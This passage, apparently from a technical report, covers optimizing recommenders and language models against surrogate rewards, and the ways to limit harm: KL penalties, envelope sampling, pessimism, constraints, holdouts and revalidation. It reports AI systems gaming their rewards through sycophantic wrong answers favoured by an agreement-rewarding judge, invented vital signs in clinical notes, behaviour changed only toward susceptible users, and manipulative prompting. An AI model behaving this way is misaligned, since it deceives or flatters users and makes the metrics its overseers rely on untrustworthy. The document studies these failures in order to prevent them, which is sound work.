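The penalty protects the long-term outcome only if staying close to the starting policy in probability also limits the learner to ways of raising the metric that past tests covered. Suppose the music service's starting policy varies songs and prompting from visit to visit as much as past tests did. Both vary normally, with a standard deviation of 1 unit for songs and 0.05 units for prompting. With λ = 0.5, training on likes improves the songs by 2 units and increases prompting by only 0.02 units. The penalty prevents heavy prompting because the starting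 policy is very unlikely to produce it.

Suppose instead that the current policy shows the full animated button, one unit of prompting, on one visit in 400 and doesn't prompt anyone otherwise. The standard deviation of prompting is still 0.05, but with the same λ, the trained policy shows the button on 88% of visits, and the retention lost through prompting rises from 0.001 points to 0.044. The penalty depends on how rare the button was, not on how it affects people, so making an equally rare but excellent recommendation just as common would incur the same penalty.

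Chat assistants are more like the second case, because a language model gives almost every reply some small probability. A limit on the average divergence can also allow large changes that affect few people. If an assistant changed its behaviour only towards the susceptible 2% of users, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a divergence of 5 for those users would average only 0.1 overall.

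Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, calculated how much harm training can do despite such a penalty. They asked a language model trivia questions from users who believed a wrong answer, and gave the model a fact supporting the right one. It chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. The surrogate was a second model, the judge, instructed to reward agreement with the user. Each question had only two possible answers, so they could calculate the result of training exactly.

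| λ | Wrong answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% |
| 0.5 | 12.6% |
| 0.25 | 37.7% |
| 0.125 | 89.5% |

Even with the strongest of these penalties, the error rate doubled. A higher λ would reduce the harm further, but it would also reduce any benefit of the training. Kwa and colleagues argue that a KL penalty doesn't solve the problem when the surrogate's errors are heavy-tailed.

### Finding the judge's mistakes before training

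A developer can also correct the judge before training by asking experts to score some of the model's answers. Those answers usually come from the starting model, which rarely gives the answers the judge overrates. In the trivia experiment, even with 256 such labels, training would still have produced more than 33% wrong answers.

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose a different way to choose the answers, called envelope sampling:

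1. Train a trial copy of the model against the uncorrected judge.
2. Draw outputs from the trial copy, and keep each one with a probability that is higher for outputs the copy rarely gives.
3. Ask experts to score the outputs that remain.
4. Use the scores to correct the judge, for example by rewriting its instructions.
5. Return to the original model and train it against the corrected judge.

The method rests on a bound,

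loss ≤ (1 / 2λ) × coverage factor × remaining error

The loss is how far the final model falls short of one trained on the true reward, with both measured by the penalized objective. The remaining error is the variance of the corrected judge's mistakes across the sampling distribution. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of how often a trained model might give an output to how often the sample includes it. If that ratio is a thousand, the judge's good performance on the sample guarantees little about the final model.

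Envelope sampling minimizes the worst-case coverage factor. For each output, it takes the highest probability that training on any reward within a chosen distance of the judge's would give that output, then samples outputs in proportion to these probabilities. This assumes that the true reward lies within that distance, which a developer usually can't verify.

With 256 labels chosen this way, the trivia error rate fell to 2.1%, lower than before training. A more realistic experiment used a model that writes clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs such as blood pressure. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions based on only eight scored notes.

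| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after correcting the judge on the starting model's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after correcting the judge on envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented most of the harm, but the trained model was hardly better than the untrained one. The quality scores also came from a language model, because physicians couldn't review thousands of notes.

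The trial run may matter more than the selection in step 2. Scoring the trial copy's outputs without selection worked about as well for clinical notes, and in the trivia experiment it reduced errors to 4.8%. Selection made a large difference in a simulation where the judge overrated several bad outputs by very different amounts. There, the trial copy concentrated on the most overrated output, so its samples seldom included the others.

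No expert can say on request whether someone will still be a customer in six months, but a platform could use a trial run to decide which long experiments to conduct. In the likes example, a trial run would point the team towards tests with heavy prompting, and a few of those would be enough to show the harm.

### Pessimism and constraints

A learner can also avoid options about which it has little evidence. Pessimistic policy learning does this by maximizing a lower confidence bound,

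estimated value of the policy − c × standard error

where a larger c makes the learner more cautious. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, applied it at the social media company ShareChat. The company's recommender ranks short videos by a weighted sum of nine predicted behaviours, such as likes and shares, and the researchers wanted a learner to choose the weights.

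In an initial three-week experiment, 4.5 million users received randomly varied weights. The estimated performance of a proposed set of weights is an average of these users' results, with users who had similar weights counted most heavily. If few users had similar weights, the standard error is large, so the learner avoids the proposal unless its estimated performance is exceptionally good.

The method requires that the random experiment could have produced any choice the new policy might make. Jeunen and colleagues explain that if the experiment varies the weights only within fixed limits, a common estimator can give proposals higher values as they move past those limits, because it divides by a measure of how much data lies nearby. The learner would then gain by leaving the tested range. The researchers recommend drawing the weights from a normal distribution, which has no fixed limits.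 They also found that the usual standard errors are too small when few users are informative. In simulations, their correction made confidence intervals reliable with as little as a sixtieth of the data.

Two-week A/B tests on two platforms then evaluated the learned weights. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the change relative to the existing weights.

| | Platform A (6.4 million users) | Platform B (10 million users) |
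|---|---|---|
| Reward used in training | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |
| Share of users returning the next day | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |

The reward was a surrogate, a metric fitted to past A/B tests to detect effects on the long-term outcome with less noise. The researchers had also tried counting retained users directly, but the estimates were so imprecise that they were consistent with increases of up to 300%. The study comes close to directly testing what happens when a learner optimizes a surrogate fitted to past experiments, and it shows no reversal. But next-day visits over two weeks are weak evidence about retention months later.

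Pessimism about a surrogate doesn't protect against errors in the surrogate itself. With enough data, the lower bound on the likes gained from an animated button would be well above zero, so the learner would choose the button. A lower bound on retention would avoid this, but it requires data on retention.

A constraint on another metric can help if the harmful way of raising the surrogate also worsens that metric. The learner maximizes the surrogate while keeping, say, complaints or completed songs within a set limit. Suppose the music service requires that completed songs not fall. The learner's original choice meets this constraint because it improves the songs slightly and raises completed songs by 0.24%, even though retention falls. Limiting prompts to 0.05 units would work much better, raising retention by about 0.10 points, but the team would already have to suspect that prompts are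 a problem.

The limit must also be tight enough. If Meta had allowed its assistant's helpfulness to fall by up to 5%, the version with the smaller weight on Love reactions would have passed, even though it often said goodbye.

### Updating as the outcome arrives

The long-term outcome often becomes visible gradually. Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people keep listening to for about two months, but a new show has no two-month record. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, designed a bandit that uses each day's listening as it comes in:

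1. Use complete records of older shows to learn the usual pattern of listening and how early listening relates to later listening.
2. Take that pattern as the initial belief about each new show.
3. As people try the show, compare their early listening with what the belief predicted, and revise the belief about all the days, including those still to come.
4. Add up the days to get a belief about total listening, including how uncertain it is.
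5. Draw a random value from each show's belief, recommend the show with the highest draw, and repeat as more data arrive.

The revision in step 3 is

new belief = old belief + A × (observed listening − expected listening)

where A has large values for days that closely followed early listening in past shows, and smaller ones when the observations are noisy. After two months the records are complete, and with enough listeners they outweigh the initial belief.

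Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) tested the same method in a later paper, *Impatient Bandits*, using simulations that drew on Spotify listening records for 200 shows. A bandit rewarded for whether people came back to a show the next day kept making poor recommendations. A bandit that waited for complete results did about as badly for the first 60 days, then improved. The bandit that used partial results did almost as well as an imaginary one that saw the full outcome immediately. When one show was replaced every day, the partial-results bandit's cumulative shortfall from the best possible choices was less than half that of either the next-day bandit or the one that waited.

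The bandit's advantage depended on patterns learned from older shows. Without them, it did about as badly as one that waited. The method therefore relies on new shows behaving like old ones. If a show releases all its episodes in the first week, people may listen heavily at first and then have nothing left to hear, so its early results will be misleading. Complete records eventually correct the error, but a platform that constantly adds new items will always have some whose early results it can't yet check.

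Spotify also ran a two-month A/B test on a recommender serving hundreds of millions of users. Zhang and colleagues report substantial improvements, and the company then adopted the method for podcast recommendations. The live version ranked lists of shows and didn't deliberately explore uncertain ones, so the test supports using partial results but not the complete bandit algorithm.

### Allowing for direct effects

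Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, bring past long-term outcomes into training in a different way. Their method, LOPE, splits the expected long-term outcome into two parts:

q(x, a, s) = g(x, s) + h(x, a, s)

Here x describes the user, a is the action taken and s the short-term result. The function g is the part that the short-term result predicts, and h is the rest, which can depend on the action. The surrogacy assumption says that h is always zero, whereas LOPE estimates it. The estimated value of a new policy π₁ is the average over past users of

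w(x, s) × [r − ĥ(x, a, s)] + ĥ(x, π₁)

where r is the user's actual long-term outcome, ĥ is a model of h, and ĥ(x, π₁) is that model's average prediction under the new policy. The weight w is how much more common a short-term result is under the new policy than under the old one. If 10% of similar users finished an album under the old policy and 20% would under the new one, each past user who did so counts twice. This is usually less noisy than the weighting in the refugee simulation, which needed past cases with the same action.

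The estimate is unbiased if the new policy produces only short-term results that also occurred under the old one, and if ĥ correctly captures how actions with the same short-term result differ in their long-term effects. These conditions are weaker than surrogacy, but they still require evidence about each action. If two changes raise likes equally, one through better songs and one through prompts, the model has to capture that the prompts are worse for retention, which it can't learn from past data that contain almost no prompting.

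In simulations, LOPE did better than existing methods, especially when surrogacy failed badly and the long-term outcome was noisy. It also gave more accurate estimates on records of A/B tests from a music streaming platform. Saito and colleagues also show how to train a policy on these estimates, but they used the real records only to test estimation.

### Blending the surrogate with the outcome

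Sometimes an experiment measures the outcome the company cares about in time, but too imprecisely to decide anything by itself. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* proposes launching a change if a weighted average,

a × effect on surrogate + (1 − a) × effect on outcome

is significantly positive. The best weights are approximately proportional to

(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ

where Σ is the covariance of true effects across past experiments, Ω the covariance of the metrics across users, and n the number of users in each arm. The threshold for significance is z, and Γ contains the covariance of each metric's true effects with the outcome's. As n grows, the noise term 2Ω/n disappears and all the weight moves to the outcome.

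In the paper's main simulation, true effects have a standard deviation of 1 on the surrogate and 0.1 on the outcome, with a correlation of 0.8. Suppose a learner finds a change that raises the surrogate by 1 and lowers the outcome by 0.1. With the simulation's other settings, the rule would treat it as follows:

| Users in each arm | Weight on the surrogate | Chance of launching the harmful change |
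|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.93 | over 99% |
| 5,000 | 0.37 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 81% |
| 20,000 | 0.11 | 16% |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | close to 0% |

Even a weight of 0.11 gives the surrogate slightly more influence than the outcome, because its effects are typically ten times as large. The rule is meant to do well on average across changes like those in the past, and a change this harmful would be very rare among them. A learner that searches for large effects on the surrogate would find such changes more often, so the same rule would give the surrogate too much weight.

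The paper also fitted the rule to its Netflix tests, with clicks as the surrogate and plays as the outcome. Clicks got 52% of the weight at the median test size and about 10% at 25 million users per arm. The blend had a higher estimated return than either metric alone, but this was calculated retrospectively. Plays were noisy rather than delayed, and a blend can't help while the outcome is still unknown. The rule is also for making launch decisions rather than training a learner.

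### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ in how long they take, what data they need and how they handle a harmful route that past experiments never tested.

| Method | Wait for the long-term outcome | Data needed | Protection against an untested route |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | None | The starting policy | Good only if the starting policy never takes the route |
| Pessimism | None if the reward is a surrogate | Randomized choices | Avoids choices unlike those in the data, but trusts the surrogate |
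| Constraints | None | Another metric | Good only if the route worsens that metric |
| Envelope sampling | Until experts have scored the outputs | A trial run and new labels | Good if the trial run finds the route |
| Impatient Bandits | Starts within days and improves over two months | Complete records of similar items | Poor at first, better as outcomes arrive |
| LOPE | None if past outcomes are on record | Long-term outcomes for past actions | Poor |
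| Blending | Until the experiment measures the outcome | Past experiments and a large new one | Good only in large experiments |

The live evidence comes from tests of ShareChat's ranking weights and Spotify's podcast recommendations, and neither test ran for more than about two months. The results for KL penalties and envelope sampling come from laboratory experiments with language models, and the results for LOPE and blending come from simulations and past records.

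If a route is truly new, a company can learn its effect on the long-term outcome only by trying it and waiting. Limiting the learner makes the wait less risky, so it makes sense to combine the two approaches. The company could let the policy move a short distance, measure the outcome, correct the reward and then allow another step. With a 60-day outcome, the policy could take about six steps a year.

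## Holdouts and periodic revalidation

To measure how each policy change affects the outcome, a company needs a group of users who didn't receive it. Retention can fall after a launch because of the season or a competitor's offer, and only a random comparison group can separate their effects from the policy's. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments, and the workshop participants thought that even a few were often worth running.

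### Keeping users on the old policy

The simplest holdout is a random group that stays on the old policy after launch. Schultzberg says that after an A/B test, Spotify often releases the change to 90% of users and keeps 10% on the old version for several weeks. Several weeks may be too short to measure long-term retention, but the company can compare the two groups' retention at, say, six weeks. The comparison shows whether the change still helps once people have got used to it.

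Spotify's *What is a Holdback?* recommends holdouts, which the company calls holdbacks, for changes that affect revenue and for features whose early success may come from novelty, but not for bug fixes or small interface changes. A policy trained on a surrogate also seems to warrant a holdout, because the learner has specifically improved early results.

However, a frozen policy gets worse with age. A recommender frozen in January can't suggest songs released in March, so a long comparison will overstate the benefit of the new policy. The new policy may also win because its model is better, even if its reward is worse, so this kind of holdout tests the whole policy, not just the surrogate.

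### Measuring many changes at once

A cumulative holdout measures the total effect of everything the company releases over a period. Spotify (2020), in *Spotify's New Experimentation Platform (Part 2)*, and Spotify's *Lesson 4*, part of a course on experimentation, describe the procedure:

1. At the start of a quarter, set aside a random group of users.
2. Keep them out of every experiment and release during the quarter.
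3. At the end, give a random half of the group all the changes that shipped, and leave the other half as they were.
4. Compare the two halves, and set aside a new group for the next quarter.

Adding up the effects from separate tests is easier than running a holdout, but the winner's curse inflates the sum and the tests miss interactions between changes. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* reports that holdouts have revealed changes that each looked positive alone but had a negative combined effect over several months. Spotify doesn't give the number of cases or the size of the effects, and it sells software for running such tests, but the claim is plausible. It is especially relevant to a learner that retrains weekly and so ships 13 versions a quarter.

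Dividing the holdout group makes the result less precise. Suppose a service with 10 million users holds out 5% of them, and 80% of users normally stay. Comparing the two halves, with 250,000 users each, can reliably detect a change in retention of about 0.32 percentage points. Comparing all 500,000 with the other 9.5 million could detect 0.16 points, but those 9.5 million have also been through the quarter's failed experiments. Dividing the group also delays the result. If the outcome takes 63 days to measure, the result arrives about five months after the quarter began.

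Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* warns that a single team can contaminate the holdback group by forgetting to exclude the held-out users. It also suggests that a team running five experiments a quarter probably doesn't need a holdback. *Lesson 4* advises against leaving out changes whose effects seem small. That is good advice for checking a surrogate, since many small errors in the same direction can add up.

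### Serving some users at random

A holdout on the old policy doesn't show how any third policy would have done. For that, a company can give a small share of users random interventions with known probabilities, as Thumbtack did with 10% of its traffic and Yang and colleagues did in a more targeted way at The Boston Globe. The estimated value of a policy π is then the average, over these users, of

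Y × π(a | x) / p(a | x)

where Y is the long-term outcome, a the intervention the user got, p the probability with which the experiment chose it, and π the probability with which the policy would have chosen it. With five equally likely messages, a user who happened to get the message that the policy would have sent counts five times, and everyone else counts zero.

The random slice also provides data on arms that the learner has stopped using, so a team can keep checking whether the arms that do best on the surrogate also do best on the outcome. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating this check periodically in case the relation between the two changes.

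The slice gives imprecise results unless it is large. If 350,000 users get one of five messages at random, each message reaches 70,000, and the team can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 points or more between two messages. The slice also covers only the options on the list. A chat assistant can't send random text, but it could choose at random among a few sensible replies.

### Comparing learners with different rewards

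The most direct way to test a surrogate as a training target is to randomly assign users to learners that differ only in their reward. In the likes example, the music service could train one recommender on likes and another on completed songs, using the same model and set of options. If the recommender trained on likes gets more likes but lower retention than the other, likes are the worse reward, regardless of how well they predicted retention in past experiments.

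Each learner should train only on data from its own users. Otherwise the recommender rewarded for likes would also learn from people whose songs the other recommender chose, and the two could become more alike than if the company had launched each one alone.

With the numbers used earlier, rewarding likes lowers retention by 0.02 points and rewarding completed songs raises it by 0.10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the service would need about 1.7 million users for each learner.

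A learner in such a test has less data than it would have after a full launch, so it may miss a harmful way to raise likes that it would find later. To check for this, the company could train each learner twice, once with a strong penalty on distance from the starting policy and once with a weak one. If weakening the penalty raises likes but lowers retention, optimizing harder for likes is already harmful.

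Little public evidence comes from this design. Thumbtack's team didn't run the comparison. Google and Meta both compared rewards this way. Google tested a reward for variety but relied partly on a proxy for the long-term result. Meta tested different weights on Love reactions, but its paper didn't report retention.

### The cost in users and time

The number of users needed to compare a holdout with everyone else is approximately

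N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × r(1 − r) × [1/h + 1/(1 − h)] / δ²

where r is the retention rate, h the share of users held out and δ the smallest change worth detecting. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the change. With r = 0.80 and δ = 0.002 (0.2 percentage points), the formula gives these sizes:

| Share held out | Users in all | Users held out |
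|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.7 million | 317,000 |
| 5% | 6.6 million | 330,000 |
| 10% | 3.5 million | 349,000 |
| 50% | 1.3 million | 628,000 |

The number of people who must be held out to detect a given change barely depends on their share of all users, as long as that share is small. A very large platform can therefore hold out 1% of its users, while one with 3.5 million has to hold out 10%. Detecting a change half as large requires four times as many users.

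Holding out 10% of users does little harm compared with missing a harmful policy. If the new policy raises retention by 0.2 points, withholding it from 349,000 users loses the service about 700 of them. If the policy lowers retention by the same amount, the service loses about 6,300 of the 3.1 million users who have it.

The delay is harder to reduce. Suppose the outcome takes 63 days and the company retrains its policy every week. It ships nine versions, on days 0, 7, 14 and so on up to day 56, before it can check the first on day 63. If enrolling enough users takes two weeks, it ships eleven versions before that check. Lee and colleagues point out that more traffic makes smaller effects detectable but doesn't shorten the wait for outcomes. Measuring retention at six weeks, as Spotify sometimes does, would reduce the nine versions to six.

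To check the first version itself, the company also has to keep some users on it for all 63 days. Doing this for every version would require nine frozen groups at a time. With 350,000 people in each, they would include nine-tenths of the users on a service with 3.5 million. It is more practical to freeze every ninth version and leave the other eight unchecked.

### Comparing predictions with results

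Revalidation uses these groups to test the surrogate repeatedly on the learner's own policies:

1. Before releasing a version, record the long-term effect that the surrogate predicts, and decide which results would lead the company to stop training or roll back.
2. Release the version, keeping a random group on the old policy and another on this version for the full period.
3. When the long-term outcomes arrive, compare the observed effect with the prediction.
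4. If the result crosses a threshold, stop or roll back. Otherwise, refit the surrogate with the new data and continue.

A wrong prediction is often easier to detect than harm. In the likes example, the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.39 points and the true effect is −0.02. With 3.5 million users and a 10% holdout, the observed effect has a standard error of about 0.07 points. A loss of 0.02 points would be indistinguishable from zero, and detecting it reliably would require about 350 million users. But the gap between the predicted and true effects is 0.41 points, or nearly six standard errors, and 830,000 users would usually be enough to detect it.

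This calculation leaves out the prediction's own error. Sigerson and colleagues warn that the usual confidence intervals for a surrogate index learned from usage records can be much too narrow, because they omit bias from confounding. A team could instead base the margin of error on how far off the index's predictions were in earlier long experiments.

A harmful policy and a wrong prediction call for different responses. If the policy has clearly lowered retention, the company should roll it back. If retention is about level but the surrogate predicted a large gain, the company can keep the policy but stop training on that surrogate.

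The chance of keeping a harmful policy also depends on the rollback rule. If the company rolls back only when retention is significantly lower than in the holdout, then with the sample above, a policy that lowers retention by 0.2 points would pass the check 20% of the time. If the company instead keeps a policy only when a one-sided 95% confidence limit rules out a loss of 0.2 points, that policy would pass 5% of the time. The company would also reject a harmless policy 12% of the time. The stricter rule seems sensible for a learner with many new options, since wrongly rejecting one policy usually does little harm.

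Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result as a seasonal dip. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, six checks a year have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the team should allow for the number of checks when it sets the threshold. Lee and colleagues recommend monitoring the long-term outcome throughout and keeping the previous policy ready as a fallback. A rollback may not work immediately, though, since people who have learned to ignore a service's notifications may keep ignoring them for some time.

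### Refitting the surrogate

Refitting the same model with the learner's results added to the old data may hardly help. Suppose the music service has 200 past tests and adds the learner's policy, which raised likes by 4.1% and lowered retention by 0.02 points. The slope falls only from 0.096 to 0.088, so the refitted surrogate still predicts that this policy will raise retention by 0.36 points. The service would need about 200 such results before the slope reached zero.

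A better refit would measure songs and prompts separately, for example by adding completed songs to the index. One check would show that the surrogate had failed, but even with that refit, the service would need about nine checks of this size before the estimated harm from prompting was two standard errors from zero. At six checks a year, that would take a year and a half.

Another solution is to give more weight to past experiments that resemble the new one. Hartog and colleagues do this with the DoorDash experiments. For each new experiment, they find past ones whose effects followed a similar path from day 6 to day 19, then use those to predict the new one's effect on day 55. The method needs only each experiment's daily average effects, not individual users' records.

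Hartog and colleagues tested the method in date order, as a company would have to use it. They used the first 50 experiments to predict the next 50, then repeated this with larger sets of up to 140. The method was more accurate than predicting the outcome level in each group and subtracting, an improvement they call substantial. They had no user-level data, so they couldn't compare the method directly with an ordinary surrogate index.

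The method could still fail when a learner optimizes the metric. It assumes that new experiments come from the same distribution as past ones, and it matches the shape of the early effects but not their size. If a 1% rise in likes from better songs and a 4% rise from prompting listeners to like songs follow the same path over time, the method treats them as similar. Hartog and colleagues suggest also matching on other information, such as the target population. For the music service, it would be more useful to match on how much each experiment changed the prompts.

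Meta instead uses past experiments as instruments for a model that predicts long-term changes in new ones, as described in a 2026 case study by Day, Dalton and colleagues, *Learning robust, long-run surrogate metrics with modeling and instrumental variables*, which Sigerson and colleagues cite. An instrument changes the surrogate for reasons unrelated to users' own characteristics, as random assignment to an experiment does. The model is also regularized, meaning that fitting penalizes extreme weights, which helps when there are few long experiments for each short-term metric.

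*Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Inference with Many Weak Instruments* (2025) sets out the general idea. The analyst looks for a function h of the surrogate S that satisfies

E[Y − h(S) | arm] = 0 for every past arm

The average prediction has to match the average long-term outcome in each arm. Fitting to these averages avoids the confounding in ordinary usage records, but with many small experiments the fit still needs the kind of noise correction that Bibaut and colleagues use at Netflix.

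The method also assumes that past interventions affected the outcome only through the surrogate. If the arms include the learner's policies, the direct effects of those policies can distort h. A flexible function could fit both the song tests and the learner's policy by predicting that small increases in likes improve retention and large ones don't. It would then predict almost no benefit from a 4.1% rise in likes produced entirely by better songs, when the true gain would be 0.41 points. If no function fits all the arms, the team has evidence of a direct effect.

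The learner can also exploit the refitted surrogate. Once the index includes completed songs, a recommender that controls autoplay might keep playing music after people have fallen asleep, and the company would need another 63 days to learn how that affects retention. If repeated refitting doesn't make the predictions more accurate, the company should restrict the learner or stop training it on the surrogate.

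### Problems with long holdouts

A long experiment may not measure the effect of the policy the company is now using. After 63 days of weekly retraining, most users have been through nine versions. Retention could still be higher than in the holdout because the early versions were good, even if the latest one is driving people away. Sigerson and colleagues say that separating the effects of such refinements is an open problem. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* proposes a model in which long-term effects can depend on the treatment itself as well as on short-term metrics. If the company freezes one version for the whole experiment, it can measure that version's effect, but not how the next one will perform.

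The choice of versions to follow up can also bias revalidation. If the company keeps measuring only the versions with good early results, it learns little about the surrogate's errors on the others. It should decide in advance which versions to follow, perhaps by taking every ninth. If it has to withdraw a version early, it can still record how many of the people who had that version are active on day 63, although this measures only the effect of a brief exposure.

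Training the learner on data from the holdout creates another complication. Random interventions are valuable training data, and a bandit may perform well partly because it has them. If the company ends the random slice after launch, the bandit loses this data and may get worse. But Sigerson and colleagues note that keeping the holdout data separate can also make the experiment differ from the launched system, because the tested learner has less data than it would have after launch. It is best to test the learner with the same access to data it will have after launch, and to reserve some users' outcomes for evaluation only.

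Holdouts can also miss people. Many experiments enrol users when they open the app, so they include too many heavy users and nobody who stays away throughout the test. Suppose a policy raises retention by 0.1 percentage points among the 80% of users who are active during enrolment, but lowers the chance that the other 20% return by 0.6 points, perhaps because its notifications annoy them. The experiment shows a gain of 0.1 points, while the overall effect is a loss of 0.04 (0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.6). Assigning everyone on the user list, and counting those who never return, would reveal the loss. The list would still exclude people who join later, who may respond differently.

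### When to check

The length of the outcome limits how soon a full check can finish, but a company can start a check or pause training early. Reasonable triggers include:

- The surrogate rises more than in any past experiment.
- The policy starts relying heavily on an option that was rare before.
- The components of an index stop moving together.
- The team adds a new kind of intervention or replaces the model with a much more capable one.
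- Retention at two or four weeks falls well below the predicted path.

These triggers can fail to detect a problem. A learner may raise the surrogate by an ordinary amount in an unusual way, and Facebook's integrity holdout still looked good after a month. The triggers can justify checking sooner, but they don't replace scheduled checks.

No published study appears to have compared different revalidation intervals. Spotify's search team uses its quarterly holdouts to report the total effect of its product changes, so the schedule partly reflects business reporting. Sigerson and colleagues say that a surrogate learned from old notification experiments can become outdated as the experiments change, but they don't say how quickly. At The Boston Globe, there was some evidence that the relation between subscribers' characteristics and their revenue had changed in the 11 months between experiments,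 but one newspaper's experience can't establish a schedule for other organizations.

A company could estimate its own interval from past experiments with a date-ordered test like DoorDash's. It would fit the surrogate on experiments completed before a given date, then measure how the prediction error grows for those that finished three, six and twelve months later. Hartog and colleagues point out that a larger collection of experiments gives better matches but includes older ones that may no longer be representative, so the company could use the same test to decide how much old data to keep.

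Such a test measures how quickly a surrogate goes out of date as people change the product. A learner might change the product as much in a week as the company's designers did in a year, so the schedule for checks should also depend on how far the policy has moved. If the company limits how far the policy can move from the last version that passed a check, a fast learner will reach the limit early and have to wait for a check, while a slow one can keep training until the next scheduled check.
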